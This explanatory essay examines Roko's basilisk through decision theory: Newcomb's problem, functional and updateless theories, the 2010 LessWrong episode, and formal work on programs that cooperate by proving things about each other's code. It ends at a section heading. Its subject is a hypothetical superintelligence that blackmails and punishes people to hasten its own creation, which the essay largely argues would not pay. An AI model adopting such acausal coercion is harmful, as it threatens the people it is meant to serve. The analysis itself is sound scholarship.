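# Would a superintelligent AI model humans who are thinking about its incentives to punish them?

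## The question and the decision theory behind it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who foresaw it and did not help to create it. A user named Roko posted it in 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI. The AI is a superintelligence, far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. It punishes these people because the prospect of suffering would have pushed them to help. Nobody delivers this threat, so people alive today have to work it out by reasoning about the AI's incentives. Since the threat can influence only those who have worked it out, merely following the argument seems to put a person in danger. The thought experiment is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that killed with a glance.

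A threat that nobody sends, and that the target infers by reasoning about what the threatener would do, is an acausal threat. Whether such a threat could ever work is a question in decision theory and game theory. The scenario bundles together four claims about it, and they can come apart:

1. The superintelligence thinks about the people who preceded it.
2. It models what those people thought about its incentives.
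3. This links its policy to their conduct, so that what it would do made a difference to what they did.
4. Punishing the people who refused therefore pays.

Claims 1 and 2 concern whether a superintelligence would think about such humans, while claims 3 and 4 concern whether doing so would give it a reason to hurt them. The second pair does not follow from the first, though it is easy to assume that it does. A historian can reconstruct in detail what a Roman senator hoped posterity would think of him, and she is part of that posterity, but this gives her no reason to oblige him.

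Claim 3 also depends on a person's responsiveness, which is the degree to which her conduct depends on what the AI would really do, as opposed to what she imagines it would do. If she helps to build the AI, or refuses, because of what she imagines, then the AI's real policy did not affect her choice. Much of the later argument depends on how large responsiveness could be.

### First-order and higher-order modelling

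A father tells his daughter that they won't go to the zoo on Saturday unless she tidies her room. From experience, he expects that she won't tidy it. This is first-order modelling, because he is modelling what she will do. He may also know that she is working out whether he means it, given that he has already bought the tickets, wants to see the zoo himself, and has backed down twice this month. He is then modelling what she thinks about his own thinking, which is higher-order modelling.

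The higher-order model is useful to him. For instance, he can use it to decide to hold off buying tickets next time. If the room is still a mess on Saturday, he usually has a reason to cancel the trip, because there will be other Saturdays and she will remember. The superintelligence in the basilisk scenario lacks that reason, because by the time it exists, the people it might punish have already made their choices. Follow-through, or carrying out the punishment after the target has refused, can no longer change what the target did, so something other than deterrence next time has to justify it. Defenders of the scenario look for that justification in a puzzle about prediction.

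### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". A player faces two boxes and may take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed her choice and left. It put the million in box B if it guessed that she would take only that box, and left box B empty if it guessed that she would take both.

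| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The player knows all this, the predictor knows that she knows it, "and so on". Nozick used that last phrase in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, when Gardner turned his Scientific American column over to him to answer readers' letters. It brings higher-order modelling into the puzzle. Some readers proposed to decide sincerely on box B while the predictor was still watching, hoping they would change their minds at the last minute. Nozick replied that they gave the predictor too little credit. A good enough predictor also foresees the change of mind, which is itself a thought about the predictor.

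Two arguments about what to do conflict. The first is based on the expected payoff of each row in the table. Let *p* be the probability that the prediction matches the choice. A player who takes only box B can expect *p* × $1,000,000. A player who takes both can expect *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000, which comes to $1,001,000 − *p* × $1,000,000. The two are equal when *p* = 0.5005, and above that figure the player who takes only box B has the higher expected payoff given her choice. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she can expect $990,000, while a player who takes both can expect $11,000. Many of Gardner's readers did this calculation and thought it settled the puzzle.

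A predictor barely better than a coin flip is good enough here, but accuracy alone doesn't determine which choice has the higher expected payoff. Suppose that nine players in ten take only box B, and a lazy predictor guesses "only box B" every time. It is right 90% of the time, but box B is full whatever any particular player does, so she should take both. Her best choice depends on how much more likely box B is to be full if she takes it alone than if she takes both. Taking only box B has the higher expected payoff when this gap exceeds $1,000/$1,000,000, or a tenth of a percentage point. (For a predictor who is equally good with both kinds of player, the gap is 2*p* − 1, so the required accuracy is again just over 0.5005.) Responsiveness measures the same gap in the basilisk. A human who guesses about a superintelligence may guess correctly and still have no responsiveness, if she would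 have made the same guess about a different machine.

The other argument, for taking both boxes, goes column by column. Box B is already full or empty, and nothing the player does now can change that. If it is full, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way, she is $1,000 better off taking both. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory (CDT), the rule of choosing the act whose physical effects are best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probability of an outcome counts in an option's favour only to the extent that the probability depends causally on the option. The causal theorist accepts the arithmetic about *p* but denies that it bears on the choice.

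Nozick's best case for the causal view is about a man who does not know which of two men was his father. One of them died young of a hereditary disease, and the gene for the disease also inclines its carriers to scholarship. The son must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he mildly prefers graduate school. Choosing it would be evidence that he carries the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should therefore play baseball to make an early death less likely, and surely he was right. The identity of the father has been fixed for decades, and causal theorists hold that the contents of box B are fixed in the same way.

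### How the logical theories answer

Logical decision theories (timeless, updateless and functional) also consider what follows when a procedure running elsewhere is the same as one's own decision procedure or can predict it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, developed the timeless version. His forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarizes it in a sentence that begins, "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". He illustrates the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the Mars display knows what the Venus display shows before light could travel between them, because both displays depend on the same fact of arithmetic.

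In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) apply this to the boxes. If a predictor is reliable because it has an accurate model of the player, it is in effect running her decision procedure, so the player and the predictor are like the two calculators. When she imagines taking both boxes, she should therefore imagine that the predictor foresaw this and left box B empty, and when she imagines taking only box B, she should imagine it full. Taking only box B is then clearly better.

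The same reasoning does not give the son a reason to play baseball, because the gene does not contain a model of his deliberation, and whether he has it does not depend on what he concludes. This also separates the logical theories from evidential decision theory, an older rival to CDT on which the best act is the one that would be the best news. An evidential theorist also takes only box B, but on the standard reading she has to treat the son's choice as evidence about the gene.

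Even a causal decision theorist can test for the difference. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines offering a causal decision maker the chance to irrevocably resolve to take only box B before the predictor makes its move. He should accept, because at that moment the resolution physically causes the predictor to fill the box. The son, however, would have no reason to accept an offer to irrevocably resolve to play baseball. Commitment means binding oneself to a policy so that later incentives cannot change it. That causal agents would commit in the first case but not the second is good evidence that the two cases differ. It is weaker evidence about what to do when the boxes are already on the table and no commitment was made.

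The causal theorist has a serious reply. People who take only box B do walk away rich, but that is because the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, which is no criticism of rationality. The player who takes both boxes and finds $1,000 was never in a position to get the million, and she took all the money there was. Nozick stressed that she expects this result. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report on the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, defends taking both boxes even when both are transparent, since this guarantees $1,000 more. It also grants that almost everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up with a million.

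Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards a choice that any agent can make, regardless of how the agent reasons. The predictor would be unfair in the relevant sense if it paid only agents that pick options in alphabetical order. *Two-boxing is irrational* instead argues that the only aim a player can cite for taking both boxes, to get more than she would have got by taking one, is not intelligible once she knows what she is going to do.

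These arguments have not produced agreement. Nozick favoured taking both boxes, but suspected that an adequate solution would go deeper than his. Of the first 148 letters to Scientific American, 89 favoured taking box B alone and 37 favoured taking both. Professional philosophers lean towards taking both. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* gives the result of a 2020 survey as 39.0% for both boxes and 31.2% for one. So the basilisk depends on a position that a plurality of the relevant profession rejects. This does not rule out the scenario, because the scenario depends on how a superintelligence would decide, and a poll of philosophers is thin evidence about that. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that humans rarely meet exact copies or oracular predictors of themselves, whereas other agents can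 duplicate or inspect an AI system's code. AI systems may therefore face such puzzles fairly often.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect. They play once and cannot communicate. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The players are perfect psychological twins, who reason from the same considerations to the same conclusion.

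The payoff table is the same as for Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the contents of box B, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are essentially the same. A causal agent defects. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains why using smaller payoffs: 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. If the twin cooperates with some fixed probability *p*, the agent gets 2*p* by cooperating and 2*p* + 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so both twins defect and each gets 1. An agent that follows a logical decision theory does not hold *p* fixed while varying its own choice, because the two outputs cannot differ. It compares 2 each for cooperating with 1 each for defecting, and cooperates purely out of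 self-interest.

The match need not be perfect. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two players whose decision procedures are similar enough that the other player matches one's choice 80% of the time. With the dollar sums above, cooperating is then worth $800,000 and defecting $201,000. With the smaller payoffs, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, and defecting becomes the better choice once the match falls below 75%. The required match depends on the stakes, and the well-known figure of just over one half assumes a prize a thousand times larger than the extra gain from defecting. Against a player who does not share the procedure at all, such as one who follows CDT, the logical agent defects.

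This is what people mean by "acausal" cooperation. No effect travels between the parties, backwards in time or otherwise. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) preferred the term "quasi-causation", with the prefix signalling that this is not true causation. In his example, a person who wants a bird dead in the other half of a divided universe need only throw a stone in the right way in his own half. Correlation alone does not establish acausal dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. Buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink. The dependence exists only where both parties compute the same thing, or where one of them has an accurate model of the other. A human and a superintelligence are plainly not twins, so the basilisk has to rely on accurate modelling, and the modelling has to run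 in a particular direction.

### Acts and policies

In a puzzle devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the bargain, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once he is in the city, paying gains him nothing, so if he follows causal decision theory, he will not pay. He knows this in the desert, so he cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves him there.

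The traveller's trouble is that he evaluates acts one at a time, each in the light of everything he has learned so far. The alternative is to evaluate policies. A policy is a mapping from what one might observe to what one would then do, and an updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its situation, even where the act no longer pays. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the procedure formally. For every possible mapping *f*, the agent computes

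EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*),

where the sum runs over the possible histories *E*, U(*E*) is the value of a history, and M(*f*, *E*) is the weight the agent gives to that history if it implements *f*. It keeps the mapping with the highest total. Only then does it look at its actual observation and do what the mapping prescribes. An updateless traveller pays the driver, and for that reason gets the ride.

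Updateless and functional decision theory combine two separate ideas, choosing policies and respecting logical connections. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish them precisely. A causal agent picks the act with the best expected result given its observations, counting only the act's physical consequences. A functional agent picks the decision rule with the best expected result, without conditioning on its observations, and counts a copy's behaviour as a consequence of the rule. The paper shows that moving from acts to rules is enough by itself to make an agent take one box even when it can see the million. Counting the copy's behaviour as a consequence produces cooperation with a twin.

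In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, a superintelligence predicts a human, whereas in the basilisk a human predicts a superintelligence. The human chooses first, based on a guess about what the AI will do, and the AI then acts knowing her choice. This puts the AI in the position of the traveller once he has reached the city, and the human in the position of the driver. Punishing her at that point is pointless, but a policy of punishing those who refuse to help could have looked worthwhile beforehand, provided that her guess depended on the AI's actual policy. The parallel is imperfect, because the traveller pays someone who helped him, while the AI would use resources to punish someone who did not help it.

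Soares and Fallenstein give a reason to doubt that a superintelligence that begins with CDT could turn itself into a punisher. A causal agent that expects others to predict it has an incentive to rewrite its own decision procedure, but only for the sake of predictions that the rewrite can physically influence. If it rewrites itself on Tuesday, it will take into account how its choices are linked to predictions that people base on its new code from then on, but it will treat every earlier prediction as fixed. In the basilisk, people make all their predictions before the AI exists, so it would treat them all as fixed. On this analysis, the disposition to punish would have to come from something other than a causal agent's self-improvement, such as designers who built the AI to be updateless.

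The remaining condition concerns the human's guess. Parfit's driver is right 99% of the time about a man sitting in front of her. The human in the basilisk has to track the policy of a mind that does not exist yet and far exceeds her own, and she cannot simulate it in her head. The theory has no settled answer to whether a rough, abstract line of thought about such a mind counts as the kind of model that creates a logical link. Soares and Fallenstein conceded in 2014 that no fully satisfactory formal account of logical counterfactuals existed, and three years later Yudkowsky and Soares called this the main drawback of their theory relative to CDT. Yudkowsky's early post listed more specific gaps, including how to treat computations that reason abstractly about other computations without simulating them exactly, and a person thinking about a superintelligence is, at best, a computation of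 that kind.

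## 2010: Roko's post and the first replies

Roko posted the argument on 23 July 2010 under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The burden fell on people who wanted to give everything they could to reducing existential risks, such as human extinction. Roko had written about them the day before. According to the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, some of them had partners who threatened to leave over the money.

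Many of these donors supported the Singularity Institute (SIAI), Yudkowsky's research organisation. One plan under discussion there was to build a superintelligence whose goal was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which means roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought about it for longer. Roko asked what such an AI would do about donors who had held back. His argument can be laid out as follows:

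1. An AI that carries out humanity's idealised wishes wants existential risks to be low, and it wants to exist sooner, because people die every day whom it could have saved.
2. Donations made before it exists help with both.
3. Some people know about the risks and give less than they could.
4. They would give more if they expected the AI to punish them for holding back.
5. The AI follows an acausal decision theory, so it can choose a policy for the sake of people who worked out that policy before it existed.
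6. It accepts the suffering of some donors as the price of saving many more lives.
7. So it may have committed to punishing them.

Roko concluded that there was an "ominous possibility" that the AI had "precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than 100% of their disposable income. He called this both unjust and "oh-so-very utilitarian". The AI would punish its own supporters, perhaps the less generous half of them, while people who had ignored the subject would enjoy the good future the AI brought about.

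Yudkowsky rejected the idea that such an AI would be benevolent. Torture and blackmail violate ordinary human values, so an AI that carried out humanity's considered wishes would not use them. This is a good reply to Roko's version, but the rest of the argument works just as well for an AI that has some other goal and would also have preferred to exist sooner.

### Why thinking about the argument was supposed to matter

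The threat could influence only people who had worked it out, so the AI would need higher-order modelling to distinguish them from people who merely knew about existential risk.

Roko considered a donor who gives more to avoid possible punishment, and he wrote that "the CEV-singleton is even more likely to want to punish you" if you think like that. (A singleton is an AI with no rivals.) According to the LessWrong wiki's article on Roko's basilisk, his reason was that people who had thought about the argument would have a better chance of mentally simulating the AI's source code.

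In Roko's argument, the AI can use higher-order modelling to work out whom a threat could have reached, but this does not by itself give it a reason to carry the threat out. Suppose the AI establishes that a certain donor spent the summer of 2010 worrying about it. It still has to determine whether she would have worried any less if its policy had been different. If she would have worried just as much, its policy did not influence her.

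### An objection to building the AI

Roko wanted SIAI to replace CEV with a goal that could not lead an AI to punish people who were trying to reduce existential risk. When a commenter named Gerard said that threats of torture would produce a mob at SIAI's gates and no extra donations, Roko answered, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." Popular retellings often present the basilisk as a reason to help build the AI, which is the opposite of Roko's conclusion. RationalWiki's article compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible punishment for unbelief is so large.

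*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a later LessWrong post, describes the confusion as logical. Someone who asserts "if P, then Q" may then argue for Q, or may argue against P because Q is unacceptable. Roko was arguing against P. The post adds that no critic had cited an example of anyone using the argument to solicit donations.

He also thought that most of Roko's argument was unnecessary, because if utilitarians will commit atrocities for the greater good and CEV is utilitarian, then CEV is dangerous even without acausal threats. A commenter under his post disagreed, saying that Roko was criticizing the combination of utilitarian values with a decision theory that takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The commenter has a point, since a utilitarian AI that followed causal decision theory might do many terrible things but would have no reason to carry out the punishment Roko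 described.

Roko's reaction also bears on whether the threat could benefit the AI. He had thought about the AI's incentives more carefully than almost anyone, and he responded by opposing its construction. If most people who understand the argument react as he did, a policy of punishment would make the AI less likely to exist. An AI that chooses policies for their influence on earlier people would then have a reason not to adopt it.

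Roko also proposed a way for donors to escape, which explains the post's title. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a suitable lottery happens in some branch of reality. If a donor buys a ticket and is firmly committed to giving away any winnings, then in some branch her counterpart wins and donates the money. Roko thought this would fulfil the donor's side of the bargain. But the average donation across the branches is normally less than the price of the ticket, so it is hard to see why an AI that wanted her whole disposable income would accept this.

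### Alice and Bob

The Alignment Forum article reduces the acausal part of the argument to two agents, Alice, who lives first, and Bob, who comes into existence later. Bob is an algorithm that does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice knows Bob's source code exactly, so she knows how he will behave before he exists. If she is also certain that he will exist, she seems to have to pay, even though Bob never sends her a message.

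If Bob follows causal decision theory, he won't hurt Alice. By the time he can act, she has either left him the money or she hasn't, and hurting her would use up resources without changing that. Alice can read this in his code, so she keeps her money.

The example has no numbers, but adding some shows what drives it. Let *a* be the probability that Alice pays if Bob's policy is to punish refusal, and *b* the probability that she pays if his policy is to let refusal go. Let *G* be what the money is worth to Bob and *C* what it costs him to punish her. A policy of punishing is worth *aG* − (1 − *a*)*C* to him on average, and a policy of leniency is worth *bG*. Punishing is the better policy when

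(*a* − *b*)*G* > (1 − *a*)*C*.

The difference *a* − *b* is Alice's responsiveness. Since she reads Bob's code perfectly, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the policy earns him the full sum and he never has to punish her. If she instead knew nothing about his code and paid 30% of the time out of general nervousness, *a* and *b* would both be 0.3. If the money is worth $1,000,000 and punishing costs $1,000, the policy would then bring in no extra money and cost Bob $700 on average, because he would have to punish her 70% of the time.

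Between these cases, even slight responsiveness can make the policy worthwhile. If *a* rises to 0.301 while *b* stays at 0.3, the policy brings in an extra $1,000 on average and costs $699. A superintelligence might need very few resources to punish people, so a sceptic has to argue that human responsiveness is practically zero, not just small, or that it is negative because people react as Roko did.

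The example also assumes a good deal that Roko's readers could not take for granted.

| Alice and Bob | A reader of Roko's post in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Alice knows Bob's source code exactly. | Nobody has written the AI's code. |
| Alice is certain that Bob will exist. | No particular AI is certain to exist. |
| Bob knows that Alice has read his code. | The AI has to work out what she thought from whatever records survive. |
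| Bob can do things that matter to Alice. | She may be dead, leaving the AI only a simulation of her to punish. |
| Alice gives in to threats that she believes. | She may refuse, or try to stop the AI. |

Uncertainty about whether the AI will exist protects a reader less than it seems to. Roko wrote that a reader might put the probability of the punishment at only 1%, and some months later he mentioned figures of about 1 in 500 for the harm he feared. A bad enough punishment can outweigh a donation even at those odds, so a reader who accepts the rest of the argument may still decide to donate. But her fear doesn't by itself give the AI an incentive to punish her, because a vivid fear raises *a* and *b* together, and the incentive depends on the difference between them.

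According to RationalWiki, Roko suggested that the AI might simulate a donor to predict her behaviour, then punish the simulation to influence the original. RationalWiki objects that accurately reconstructing a dead person would require data that no longer exists, and that the threat has no force for someone who does not regard a copy as herself. The second objection seems too quick, since a person can care about a copy as she would about a stranger. Neither objection offers much reassurance to a reader who expects to be alive when the AI arrives.

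The missing source code is the most serious gap. Alice can treat Bob's code as given, but the AI's code depends on people who have not yet written it. If they expected their design to torture its supporters, they could choose another. Yudkowsky later said that in their position he "would just build a different AI instead". That answer depends on how well the designers can control what they build, and they might produce a punisher without realising it.

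### The commenters' objection

Most of Roko's critics on LessWrong argued that once the AI exists, carrying out the threatened punishment would only waste resources that it could spend on its goals.

This objection is decisive against an AI that follows causal decision theory. It also shows a problem with Roko's word "precommitted". An AI cannot bind itself before it exists, and by the time it exists the donors have made their choices, so an ordinary commitment would come too late. Roko's argument therefore needs an updateless agent, which does not have to commit itself at any particular moment.

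The objection that punishment would waste resources is incomplete against an updateless agent. An updateless version of Parfit's traveller pays the driver even though he has nothing left to gain. The Alignment Forum article notes that a number of decision procedures can follow through on acausal threats by the same methods that let them keep promises and cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. It says that agents with such procedures are not necessarily open to blackmail, and that blackmailing one would take a great deal of shared information and trust. The critics therefore needed to make the stronger objection that the donor does not know the AI in the way the driver knows the traveller.

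Accounts of the thread differ. The Alignment Forum article says that LessWrong's users broadly rejected the argument, while RationalWiki's article reports that some commenters found it so compelling that they complained that reading it was dangerous. Both may be true of different people. In the discussion under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, one participant recalled that essentially nobody accepted the argument as Roko had stated it, but many users thought something similar was plausible.

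In the same discussion, another participant gave the best short defence of Roko. He said the argument is fundamentally correct if a future AI can torture people, even after their deaths, has utilitarian values, and uses a decision theory that takes one box in Newcomb's problem. But these assumptions are all about the AI, and they don't establish that any human knows enough about it to act as the predictor.

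### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied angrily on 24 July, the date given in the references of *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a journal article on the basilisk as implicit religion. Writing partly in capitals, he told Roko that thinking in sufficient detail about superintelligences considering whether to blackmail him was "the only possible thing which gives them a motive to follow through", and that he should not do it.

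Yudkowsky claimed that the AI has no motive to punish people unless they think about it in detail. He did not claim that detailed thought would be enough to give it one. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew enough detail, and he wasn't sure that he did himself. He and Roko agreed that thinking about the AI could only make a person a better target, but Yudkowsky thought this took so much detail that perhaps nobody had reached that point.

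Yudkowsky went on to describe an "obvious equilibrium" in which one should "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". In a positive trade, both parties do better than they would without it, as twins do when they both cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Blackmail leaves its target worse off than if the blackmailer had never taken an interest in her. Yudkowsky had no proof that agents would settle into this equilibrium, but wrote that it should be obvious until a better version of timeless decision theory allowed a formal proof.

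Yudkowsky's advice to refuse blackmail overlaps with his advice not to think about blackmailers in detail. If Alice ignores threats whatever Bob's code says, then *a* and *b* are both 0 and Bob gains nothing from a policy of punishing her, however well she understands him. So only people who might give in need the warning against detailed thought. Later writers worked out what a policy of refusal requires. Yudkowsky wanted to leave even the worthwhile acausal trades to a friendly AI, one that people can trust to promote good ends. He suggested that it might also cancel out the effects of people acting on "true rather than imagined blackmail", so that no blackmailer would profit.

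Yudkowsky then deleted the post and its comments and banned the topic from LessWrong. The ban lasted more than five years, according to RationalWiki's article. In his deletion notice, he mentioned psychological damage to at least some readers, and Roko himself had mentioned someone at SIAI who had terrible nightmares. Outsiders took the ban as a sign that LessWrong believed the argument. Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that Roko's original scenario had always seemed to him "obviously wrong", but that he had feared some unknown variant might work and saw no benefit to readers in exposing them to it. His 2010 comment partly supports this account, since he already doubted there that anyone had the necessary knowledge. But he also wrote in it that Roko had potentially given superintelligences an increased motive to do evil, so he plainly took the general idea seriously at the time.

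### What "sufficient detail" could mean

Yudkowsky did not define the phrase. On the most literal reading, it refers to how much a person imagines about the AI's construction, its reasoning and the punishment. Imagining more detail does not connect the picture to a real machine, since a novelist can imagine a character who will never exist in just as much detail.

A stricter reading requires her to run the AI's decision procedure in her head, as Alice in effect does with Bob's. That would create the connection, but no human can do it for a superintelligence, so on this reading nobody is in danger from thinking about the basilisk.

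However, the strict reading probably requires too much. In Yudkowsky's example, two calculators are both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who has not done the multiplication can still be certain that the answer is even, because 456 is even. She knows almost nothing about the calculation, but her belief depends on the same arithmetic as the calculators' answer. Similarly, the donor only needs to know whether the superintelligence punishes people who refuse. In principle, she could learn that from a short argument, without any simulation.

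The useful test of "sufficient detail" is whether a person's model of the AI would change if the AI's policy were different. Roko would have written the same post whether the future held a punishing superintelligence or a lenient one, unless something available in 2010 already distinguished those futures. The best defense of the scenario is that any AI with the right goals and decision theory would reach the same policy, so a person who derives the policy from those premises is tracking it. But this defense needs a derivation, and Roko did not have one. He wrote about what an AI "may" have done and what CEV "might" do, which suggests he didn't know what the policy would be.

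Any such derivation would also have to deal with a circularity. Whether punishment benefits the AI depends on whether the donor's reasoning tracks the AI's policy, and what she should conclude about that policy depends on whether punishment benefits the AI. Alice avoids this problem because Bob's code is already fixed and she can read it. If Bob is also choosing his policy by working out what Alice will conclude, each needs the other's answer first, and it is not obvious that their reasoning ever ends.

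## From 2010: formal results on agents that predict each other

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a computer program play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's source code. Each program runs the other and copies its move. Alice's program starts a copy of Bob's, which starts a copy of Alice's, which starts another copy of Bob's, and so on. No copy ever returns an answer, so neither player makes a move.

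This regress arises only if both programs simulate each other. If Bob's program always cooperates without looking at Alice's, hers can run it, get an answer and respond. Game theorists know how to model lopsided games like this, in which a stronger player understands a weaker player's strategy but not the other way round. The Future of Humanity Institute, formerly a research centre at Oxford, contrasted them with games between players of similar strength, who cannot perfectly predict each other in every situation. For example, suppose Alice wins if both players choose the same side of a coin, and Bob wins if they choose different sides. If each could predict the other perfectly, Alice would match Bob's choice and Bob would choose the opposite of hers, which cannot both happen.

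A human cannot fully simulate a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than her own, just as a pocket calculator cannot run a weather model. The AI may be able to simulate her, but the simulation would contain only her rough idea of the AI, not a working copy, so the regress never starts. She therefore needs some other way to find out what the AI would do. Researchers have found two ways for computer programs to predict each other without an endless loop.

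### Proof instead of simulation

Since the 1980s, economists and computer scientists have studied games between programs that can read each other's code. A standard early example, now called CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the smaller payoffs from the twin case (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection), a player who faces CliqueBot gets 2 by submitting CliqueBot and at most 1 by submitting anything else. Neither player gains by switching, so the two CliqueBots form what the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

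CliqueBot is very brittle. In *49*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld, who studies such programs at Carnegie Mellon University, says that an extra space in the code breaks the scheme. Looser checks of the code's text can be worse. In a tournament around 2014, several programs searched the opponent's code for particular words, and as Oesterheld remembers it, the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

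*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot responds to what the opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. Its proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express claims about programs and proofs because each can be encoded as a number. Provided that PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

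What FairBot does against another FairBot is much less obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each seems to be waiting for the other. Mutual cooperation looks consistent with their definitions, and so does mutual defection. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write □φ for the statement "PA contains a proof of φ". Löb's theorem is:

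If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

PA cannot prove the condition □φ → φ for every φ, even though anyone who trusts PA believes it for every φ. If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ is equivalent to the claim that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. Kurt Gödel had already shown that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Löb's theorem extends this result by showing that PA can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ" only when it can prove φ.

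Barasz and colleagues use the theorem to prove in five lines that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The symbol ∧ means "and".

1. □B → A, and □A → B. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof that both cooperate yields a proof about each of them.
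4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

PA proves every line, including the last. A proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of B, so FairBot 1 finds the proof it was searching for and cooperates. FairBot 2 likewise finds a proof of A and cooperates, and neither program has run the other. The derivation does not assume that the two programs have the same code, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

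FairBot as defined may search forever for a proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) addresses this with a version of Löb's theorem for programs that check only proofs up to a set length. Two FairBots with such limits cooperate if the limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. Nobody knows how high is enough in practice, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding an explicit figure for a specific proof system as an open problem.

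The same argument can also lead to mutual defection. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, consider FairBot's mirror image, a program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. In their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Two FairBots cooperate when the limit on proof length is high enough, so two mirror-image programs with the same limit defect, even though each cooperates by default. Filan compared the effect to a self-fulfilling prophecy.

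None of these papers discusses the basilisk, but a threat could fulfil itself in the same way. Suppose that a donor pays if and only if she can prove that the AI's policy is to punish refusal, and that the AI adopts this policy if and only if it can prove that she pays. (The AI's rule makes some sense, because it would never have to carry out a threat against someone who is certain to pay.) Let A be "she pays" and B be "the AI's policy is to punish refusal". The same five lines then prove that she pays. So the circularity in Roko's argument, in which each side seems to need the other's answer first, does not by itself defeat the argument. But the result depends on her following that exact rule. If she refuses regardless of what she can prove, the AI finds no proof that she pays and does not adopt the policy.

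FairBot has a weakness that bears on responsiveness. It cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues compare this to going out with a cold and infecting one's friends, to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. (The second proof may use the extra axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA alone cannot rule out that such a proof exists.)

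The second condition in effect tests responsiveness, and CooperateBot fails it because it makes the same move however its opponent behaves. An AI designed along these lines would need similar evidence that a human responds to its policy before using any resources to punish her. It would find none if she would have acted the same way whatever its policy was.

### Simulation that stops at random

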